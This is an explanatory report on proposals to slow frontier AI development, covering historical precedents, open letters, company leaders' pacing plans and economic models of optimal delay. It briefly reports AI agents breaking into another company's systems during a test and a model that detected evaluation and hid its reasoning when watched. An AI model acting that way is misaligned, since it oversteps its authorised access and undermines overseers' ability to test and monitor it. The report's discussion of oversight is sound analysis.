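# Slowing down to decide: proposals to change the culture and institutions of AI development, and the precedents from other technologies

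## What would it mean to develop AI more deliberately?

Under proposals to develop artificial intelligence (AI) more deliberately, the companies that build the most capable systems, and the governments that could regulate them, would give up some speed to gain time to test, argue and change course. Researchers and campaigners have pressed for this since 2023, and the heads of some leading AI companies now say they want slower progress too. Some proposals would stop certain work, some would require checks before it goes ahead, and others would leave the overall speed alone and try to change which technologies arrive first.

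Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. A chess program can only play chess, but a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can respond to almost any written prompt. The Conversation reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed legal and medical exams and could write software. This breadth makes frontier AI a dual-use technology, which means it can be used for good or to cause serious harm. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is as useful to someone trying to steal patient records as it is to the hospital's engineers. Developers can't easily remove the harmful uses because they rely on largely the same skill as the beneficial ones.

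AI also differs from most earlier technologies in that it can help improve itself. AI systems already write code for the companies that make them. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. People who worry about this process are largely concerned with its speed. If a step that took researchers a year came to take a month, they would have less time to notice a fault in one system before the next arrived. Some expect the process to end in superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Others expect a shortage of computing power or slow experiments to hold it back.

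### Release first, repair later

Advocates of deliberation object to the working habit expressed in Facebook's famous motto, "move fast and break things". Mark Zuckerberg (2012) explained the motto to prospective investors in *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO*. In a passage that NBC Bay Area reprinted, he wrote that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". He argued that growing companies come to fear mistakes more than lost opportunities, and that a company that builds more also learns more.

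Releasing code quickly and fixing it afterward was mostly sound engineering for the kind of software Facebook was writing. Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, two of whom worked at the company, explain why in *Development and Deployment at Facebook*. The code ran on Facebook's own servers, so engineers could replace it at any time. In the main weekly release, new code went first to internal servers that only engineers could reach, then to a few thousand machines serving a small fraction of users, and only then to everyone. If something went wrong, engineers could usually reverse the one small change responsible, which its author still remembered. They could also use a tool named Gatekeeper to switch off a faulty feature without writing new code. Under these conditions, a broken button would annoy some users for an hour, which is much less harmful than delaying a release by six months to make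 sure no button ever broke.

Even so, Feitelson and colleagues reported that Facebook held code that affected privacy to a higher standard. They wrote that some internet firms let engineers release whatever they judged ready, but that Facebook refused to because of the risk to personal data. Rolling back the code can't undo a leak of personal data. They also conceded that some faults are hard to see, such as a small error in the formula that ranks posts in a user's feed.

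The motto lasted until 2014, when Zuckerberg replaced it with "move fast with stable infra" (short for infrastructure). According to the Associated Press, he said he made the change because fixing bugs "was slowing us down". His concern was speed, and the change had little to do with caution. When the company, by then renamed Meta, listed six new values in 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that "Move Fast" was at the top.

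The motto rests on the assumption that mistakes can be repaired quickly. De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu, two academics in Ireland, dispute this with the example of algorithms that advise American judges on bail. Courts adopted them partly to reduce racial bias, but fewer black defendants went free. Engineers released version after version without fixing the problem. By their account, it took 17 years for a researcher to find that judges overruled the advice more often when it clashed with their stereotypes. Staged release and an off-switch would have helped little, because the engineers were looking for the fault in the code.

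AI products have both kinds of fault. If a chatbot gives rude answers, its maker can fix it overnight on its own servers, much as Facebook would have done. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, can't recall the copies. And if a model helps someone build a weapon, correcting the model later doesn't help the victims.

### Two default rules

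The law needs a starting presumption when nobody yet knows which sort of fault a new system will have. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the American think tank R Street Institute, has spent decades arguing for permissionless innovation, the rule that people may generally try out new technologies and business models without asking permission first. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach.

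Thierer argues that engineers learn largely from failures in use, so a law that forbids trying a technology also keeps them from learning how it fails. He applied this argument to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that such laws will lead to fewer services, higher prices and weaker growth, though the losses are hard to see because nobody counts the products that never existed. He also argues that rules written in advance tend to address the wrong harms, since legislators guard against some that never occur and overlook others that nobody imagined. He would therefore leave most problems to after-the-fact remedies such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection law.

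The rival rule is the precautionary principle. Its defenders hold that scientific uncertainty shouldn't automatically count in favour of whoever creates the risk, and that waiting for proof of harm can mean waiting until people are hurt. The classic wording comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, which stated that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* presents a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain now treat precaution in technology as tantamount to Luddism.

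The complaint that critics caricature the precautionary principle has some merit. Thierer describes the principle as holding innovations back until their creators can prove they will cause no theoretical harm. The Wingspread wording he quotes is milder, and more testing or a limit on sales would satisfy it as well as a ban would.

Thierer's own position also allows exceptions. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, he accepts the strictest controls where harms are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life, a class in which he includes autonomous weapons. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) praised America's "try-first" philosophy over Europe's "regulate-first" one and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models, but he also wanted a federal standards agency to oversee the safety and security of those models.

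Both sides would restrain a technology whose failures nobody could undo, so the dispute is over whether frontier AI is such a technology and who has to prove it. Thierer wants critics to prove the danger with a proper cost-benefit analysis. That demand is fair for a product with a record of accidents, but it is much harder to meet for an unprecedented catastrophe, which is what critics of frontier AI mostly worry about.

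### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the standard version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018), because people can't yet tell what harm a new technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

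Collingridge's example was the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his argument that in 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. People at the time complained about dust. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) named it as the chief cause of feeling against the motor car, and in Hansard (1906), the record of the British parliament, a member asks what the government would do about the danger to health from dust on the roads. A cautious regulator in 1906 might well have acted firmly against dust and done nothing about exhaust fumes.

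By the time the larger harms were obvious, too much depended on the car. Collingridge calls this entrenchment. Other technologies develop around the first, so changing it means changing many others. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a review of his work, Genus and Stirling point out that competition makes entrenchment worse. Rival firms or countries that all picture the same future compete to reach it first and stop exploring alternatives.

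Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. Facebook's release process fits that description closely, which is one reason both sides of the debate can use his dilemma. Supporters of permissionless innovation can cite the first half, that nobody can foresee the harms, to argue against legislating on guesses. The second half lets supporters of slower development ask developers to avoid commitments that they couldn't later reverse.

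Croy identified a problem with the advice to keep technology correctable. Correctability costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it, which requires estimating how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or tell which design would be cheapest to correct. Croy answers that people are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's effects. Forecasters in 1990, for example, could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors could about the car of 1908. Where little is known, Croy argues, developers should at least include some correctable options among those they pursue.

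Experience since 1980 also counts against the bleakest reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that industrial countries have managed many technological risks well. They succeeded where a new machine caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as the fumes from combustion, and where engineers could build several layers of protection into a small number of facilities, as in nuclear power. They had more trouble where the mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people responded, or where the technology was a diffuse and poorly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI looks more like this second group. But as with nuclear power, overseers have few places to watch, because a handful of companies do most of the frontier work.

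### Culture and institutions

People who want AI companies to behave differently may want a change of culture or a change of institutions. Culture here means what people in an organisation are praised or punished for. Institutions determine who has the power to approve, delay or stop a piece of work.

Facebook relied on both culture and formal rules. Its engineers were personally responsible for the code they wrote, and the company treated failures as a chance to improve rather than to assign blame. It also had rules that applied whatever an engineer's attitude. A different engineer had to review every line before release, and a small team of release engineers could put a change through extra checks if its author's earlier work had often caused problems.

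Safety culture is the set of shared habits and incentives that determine whether people report hazards, listen to warnings and stop work. If the people who listen to a worried engineer have no power to stop a launch, it can go ahead despite their sympathy. A committee with a veto also achieves little if staff have learned not to bring it bad news. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for paying too little attention to institutions, which they call the most enduring features of social life.

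Several arrangements in AI fall between the two. Under self-regulation, a profession or industry sets and enforces its own rules. One example is an AI company's safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds. These are measured levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must show stronger safeguards before it continues. An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluator can check whether the company follows its policy, but cannot stop anything unless given the power to.

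### Ways of going slower

"Slowing down" covers several different requests. All of them call for restraint, which means choosing to hold back or delay when one could go ahead.

| Kind | What it holds back | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training, testing or release of some class of AI systems | After a set time, or when the developer or a regulator lifts it |
| Moratorium | A defined kind of research or use, by agreement | When stated conditions hold |
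| Pacing | The growth of capabilities, so that safety work and oversight can keep up | No fixed end; work continues throughout |
| Staged release | Access to a finished system, which widens group by group | At general release |
| Approval before each step | The next stage of training or release, until someone with the power to refuse agrees | Afresh at every step |
| Permanent ban | A technology or a use of it, altogether | Never, unless lawmakers repeal it |
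| Differential development | Dangerous technology, relative to protective technology | No fixed end |

A proposal to pause AI development has to specify exactly what would stop. For example, in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. People could have kept using existing models. Pacing development to match oversight is harder to define, because someone has to measure how fast capabilities are growing, judge whether oversight is keeping up, and have the authority to act on the answer.

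Staged release is the least disruptive of these, and it is close to what Facebook did every week. It catches faults that appear in use, but it does not protect against hazards that arise during training or internal testing, which require an earlier check. Requiring approval before each step can provide that check. Its strictness depends almost entirely on who gives the approval, because a company's own managers have reasons to say yes that a regulator lacks. A permanent ban fits badly with a dual-use technology because it gives up the benefits along with the harms, though a ban on one particular use gives up fewer of the benefits.

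Differential development would change the order in which technologies arrive rather than slow them all down. Its supporters want protective technology to arrive before the danger it protects against, so they would move money, talent and computing power towards protective technology and hold back the dangerous kind. In biology, this might mean having vaccines and disease surveillance ready before techniques for altering viruses spread widely. In AI, it might mean getting tools that repair software flaws to the people who run hospitals and power grids before models that exploit such flaws reach everyone else. Sorting technologies this way is difficult because a tool that finds flaws for engineers to repair also finds them for attackers. Whether it protects anyone depends on who gets it first and how quickly they can act on what it finds.

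## Who has asked for slower AI development, and on what terms?

Five public calls to restrain frontier AI have drawn the most attention since 2023. Campaigners outside the industry made the first two, one for a pause and one for a ban with conditions for lifting it. Employees and chief executives of AI companies made the other three: one for the means to control the pace of development, one for actually controlling it, and one for proof of safety before each step.

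### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

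The signatories wanted AI laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and public money for safety research. But the signatories set only a minimum length for the pause, and they didn't explicitly make restarting depend on the protocols being finished.

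It was also unclear which systems the limit covered. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it didn't want to stop all AI research and described the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4, whereas the letter used "more powerful". The two descriptions can cover different models, because better training can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one.

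The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the early signatories, along with three researchers from Google's AI company DeepMind.

The pause never happened. According to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, research continued and today's systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4.

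Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. This didn't technically breach the terms he had signed, since they covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and a new company was nowhere near training one. A six-month pause would have helped a newcomer catch up with OpenAI. We can't infer Musk's motive for signing from this, but a limit set just above the best existing model restricts whoever built that model the most.

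### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's next major call was its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which didn't yet exist, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

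The second condition departed from the 2023 letter, under which experts would have decided what counted as safe. It meant the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists unanimously agreed it was safe.

The signatories were also more varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Religious leaders, actors and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed. The total is uncertain because the statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015.

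With the statement, the institute released a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That seems to read too much into the 5% figure, since a person can dislike the lack of regulation without having any view about superintelligence.

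Supporters disagreed about how much the prohibition would stop. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American AI blogger, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that no reasonable version of the policy would substantially affect AI development. He understood the signatories to mean that nobody should do anything that has a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence.

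All three readings fit the text, because the signatories asked for a ban on a result without listing the work that leads to it. A company that trains a somewhat better general-purpose model each year may be heading towards superintelligence without starting a project with that name. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to judge before a training run whether the finished system would be superintelligent.

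### The employees' request

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Reuters reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

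The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the figure as 1,324, still a small share of the workforce. A tally reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put signatories at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

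The signatories' seniority partly made up for this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's language. The statement therefore had support from management as well as staff. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

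Signing didn't commit anyone to much. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected comments from signatories, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. By contrast, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

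Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, thought the mild wording hid how bad the situation was. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if its engineers disagreed in that way. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He's probably right, given that Sawyer and Carroll could both sign the published version.

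### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, moved from wanting the option to wanting the slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote, though he added that progress would still seem fast. Companies would keep training models, but outside evaluators would confirm that they had taken enough time to make them safe. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

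1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company hosts a permanent team of these assessors, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
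3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Only the second and third steps limit the speed of development, and they depend on other companies and governments.

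China is the main difficulty with the third. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't think American companies should slow down while Chinese ones are free to continue. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. In the meantime, he wants tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China because he thinks a longer American lead would leave more room to negotiate.

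Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This is a much weaker proposal than Amodei's. If the danger is that AI systems inside a laboratory build their own successors, withholding those systems from the public doesn't remove it.

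Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. The chip controls in Amodei's plan make that accusation easy to understand and his third step harder to reach.

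### A ceiling relative to people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it OpenAI proposes two principles for standards that all frontier developers would share. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

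The second principle resembles the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish, except that all companies would share the same thresholds. The first is more unusual, because most calls for slower development seek time to solve a safety problem, after which development can go on. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match what its developers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to remove the ceiling.

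Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't specify where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories followed the rules, or what would happen to one that didn't. They did suggest a measure based on how well a model predicts text. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprinted, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei added detail to his own plan the same month by setting out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

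### The terms side by side

| Call | Who should act | What it limits | What would end the limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | All AI laboratories, or governments if they fail to | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time, after at least six months | Governments, if the laboratories don't pause themselves |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Unspecified | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support | Unspecified |
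| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government, as part of an international effort | Nothing yet; later, the speed of automated AI development | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies, then democratic governments, then all major governments | The rate at which capabilities grow | No fixed end; companies proceed once evaluators confirm their safeguards | Embedded evaluators check; governments would have to compel |
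| OpenAI, November 2026 | All frontier developers, with society deciding the ceiling | How far AI exceeds people, and each step past a threshold | The ceiling rises with human abilities and confidence in safety; proof of safeguards opens each step | Unspecified |

The enforcement column is the emptiest. This is partly deliberate, since a short statement attracts more signatures when it leaves out the mechanism. The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that the employees in July hadn't specified what form an intervention would take, and Mowshowitz replied that trying to specify one would have been a serious mistake. But the omission also makes a long list of signatories weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

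People in industry and government have also passed some of the responsibility to each other. The employees asked the US government to act because companies can't slow down alone. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) site, state lawmakers asked the companies to act because AI was likely to move faster than government could. They wanted the companies to start negotiating a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, one that third parties could verify, but not as a substitute for legislation.

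### Why company leaders joined in

In December 2022, Grace still had to argue that slowing down AI deserved consideration at all (*Let's think about slowing down AI*, 2022). One response to the fear that someone will build a catastrophic machine is to build a safer one first. Grace thought people should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building the catastrophic one.

OpenAI's leaders had accepted part of this idea by early 2023. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute quoted their statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and added, "That point is now." Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreement to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities, with an international agency to inspect the largest projects. In their public statements,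 OpenAI and its critics disagreed more about when to slow down than about whether to do so at all.

By 2026 the leaders thought the time had come or was close. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, gave recursive self-improvement and the July break-in as reasons for changing course in September. The break-in made him fear that a similar but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

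Altman's reasons overlap with these. He said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that society might need time to "harden" against each new level of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, as MyJoyOnline reported. Researchers check on a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman worried that this may tell them less as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down.

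Altman and Brockman also complained that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This helps explain why the leaders ask for shared rules even though each could slow down their own company.

Critics also see a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. The signatories of the 2023 letter had raised the same objection, writing that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

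The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company loses much less from a slowdown that binds everyone than from one it undertakes alone. Amodei himself says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers wouldn't have to sacrifice their commercial position. But a chief executive who was sincerely frightened would ask for the same thing, so we can't determine his motives from the request. Actions that hurt a company's commercial position are better evidence. OpenAI has published a measure of its models' progress that it considers competitively sensitive, and says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

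## Would more time make AI safer?

The campaigners, employees and chief executives who want slower development all assume that the extra time would be worth having. They start from the fact that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread, and people who lost control of a highly capable AI system might never regain it. Researchers learn more about such dangers as they test systems, study accidents and build defences. Developers can wait and still go ahead later with better knowledge, but they may be unable to undo a decision to go ahead now. Waiting therefore has value, but only if people use the time to learn or build something that lowers the risk.

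Grace argues that extra time would be useful for more than laboratory work. In her 2022 essay, she argues that a huge effort to delay dangerous AI could be worth it even if it gained only a couple of years. Safety research and policy work would continue, governments that can't cooperate now might be able to later, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when COVID-19 spread. The point about governments is weaker, since relations between them can also get worse. Grace had no strong view on whether to slow some AI research, though her first guess was a strong "probably".

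Most of the specific plans for the extra time are for research. According to the Indian Express, Amodei would use it to improve day-to-day operations and to work on alignment, testing and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Testing has become harder as models improve. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Some of the extra time would therefore go into replacing tests that no longer work.

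The employees' statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted, adds security measures and stronger oversight. Legislators also need time, since a contested law can easily take four years to pass. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI. In four years, he writes, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Was 2023 too early?

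Amodei argues that nobody could have made good use of a pause in 2023. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents, and they weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

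Amodei is probably right that some research had to wait for more capable models. Nobody could have learned why a group of agents attacks unrelated targets by studying models that couldn't work as agents. But other work could have started earlier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised the 2023 letter for concentrating on hypothetical threats and ignoring the existing misuse of AI. Whether or not that criticism was fair, it shows that regulators already had problems to work on. Amodei's comparison with Treebeard also weakens his argument, because institutions that move slowly need to start earlier.

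Interpretability research had also begun before 2023. In a 2025 essay on the subject, Amodei wrote that AI was ahead of efforts to understand it, and he bet that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5–10 years. Extra time at any point would have narrowed the gap between AI and efforts to understand it.

The same forecast makes "a year or two" look short. Anthropic's own alignment researchers write that solving alignment definitively "could easily take many years". This is compatible with Amodei's view, since he claims only that the risk would fall a lot, not that the problem would be solved. But it remains unclear how much safer an extra year would make AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe careful operation and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most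 problems with today's systems, but he doesn't expect this to hold for superintelligence. If he's right, two years of steady improvement might reduce the risk very little.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan treats this as the central unknown in any plan to slow AI down.

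### How long would be worth waiting?

An example with invented figures shows why this number matters so much. Suppose that launching a very powerful AI system today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a successful launch today is worth 100 points. Each year of delay reduces the remaining value by 1% because the benefits arrive later, and each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table compares the results when that share is a fifth and when it is a twentieth.

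| Years of delay | Risk if a fifth goes each year | Expected value | Risk if a twentieth goes each year | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0 | 10.0% | 90.0 |
| 1 | 8.0% | 91.1 | 9.5% | 89.6 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 91.7 | 9.0% | 89.2 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 92.1 | 8.1% | 88.2 |
| 6 | 2.6% | 91.7 | 7.4% | 87.2 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 89.5 | 6.0% | 85.0 |

If risk falls at the faster rate, waiting four years is best. The fourth year cuts the risk by just over one percentage point, slightly more than the loss from waiting another year, while the fifth cuts it by only 0.8 points. If risk falls at the slower rate, even the first year cuts it by just half a point, so it's better not to wait.

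The starting risk matters much more than the exact length of the delay. Under the faster rate, any delay of two to six years comes within half a point of the best result, although ten years is worse than no delay. If the starting risk were 50%, the best delay under the slower rate would be about 22 years. So two people who agree about how quickly safety research works can still disagree about waiting if one thinks the starting risk is much higher.

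### What waiting costs

The strongest case against long delays is that many people would die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the risks of superintelligence a subject of academic study, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

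In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be about 33%.

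Bostrom then allows safety to improve with time. The best delay in years, t*, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is launched today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1 in 1,400) afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

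With a starting risk of 10% that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a delay of about five weeks, compared with four years in the example above. The delay is shorter mostly because waiting does more harm in Bostrom's model, where 2.5% of people die each year, than in the invented example, which assumed a loss of 1%. At a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives a delay of a little over seven years. He finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk and slow progress reduces it too little to justify waiting.

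These results count only people who are already alive. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that deciding on the best date overall would require considering other important factors. An obvious one is the interests of future generations, who would lose little from a delay of a few years but everything from extinction. Someone who gives them much weight should therefore accept a longer wait.

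Economists who count consumption instead of years of life can reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In the main scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, yet a planner acting for society should still refuse to develop it unless the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which helps explain the gap between 0.28% and 97%, the Stanford University economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom summarises the answer as depending heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, with people able to tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Someone who is already rich gains little from more consumption but may gain a lot from another fifty years of life.

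In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology whose dangers are uncertain and whose damage may be irreversible. They find that gradual adoption is best because society learns about the dangers over time. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Their model deals with use rather than invention, so it supports temporarily keeping AI out of some industries more directly than it supports a halt to training.

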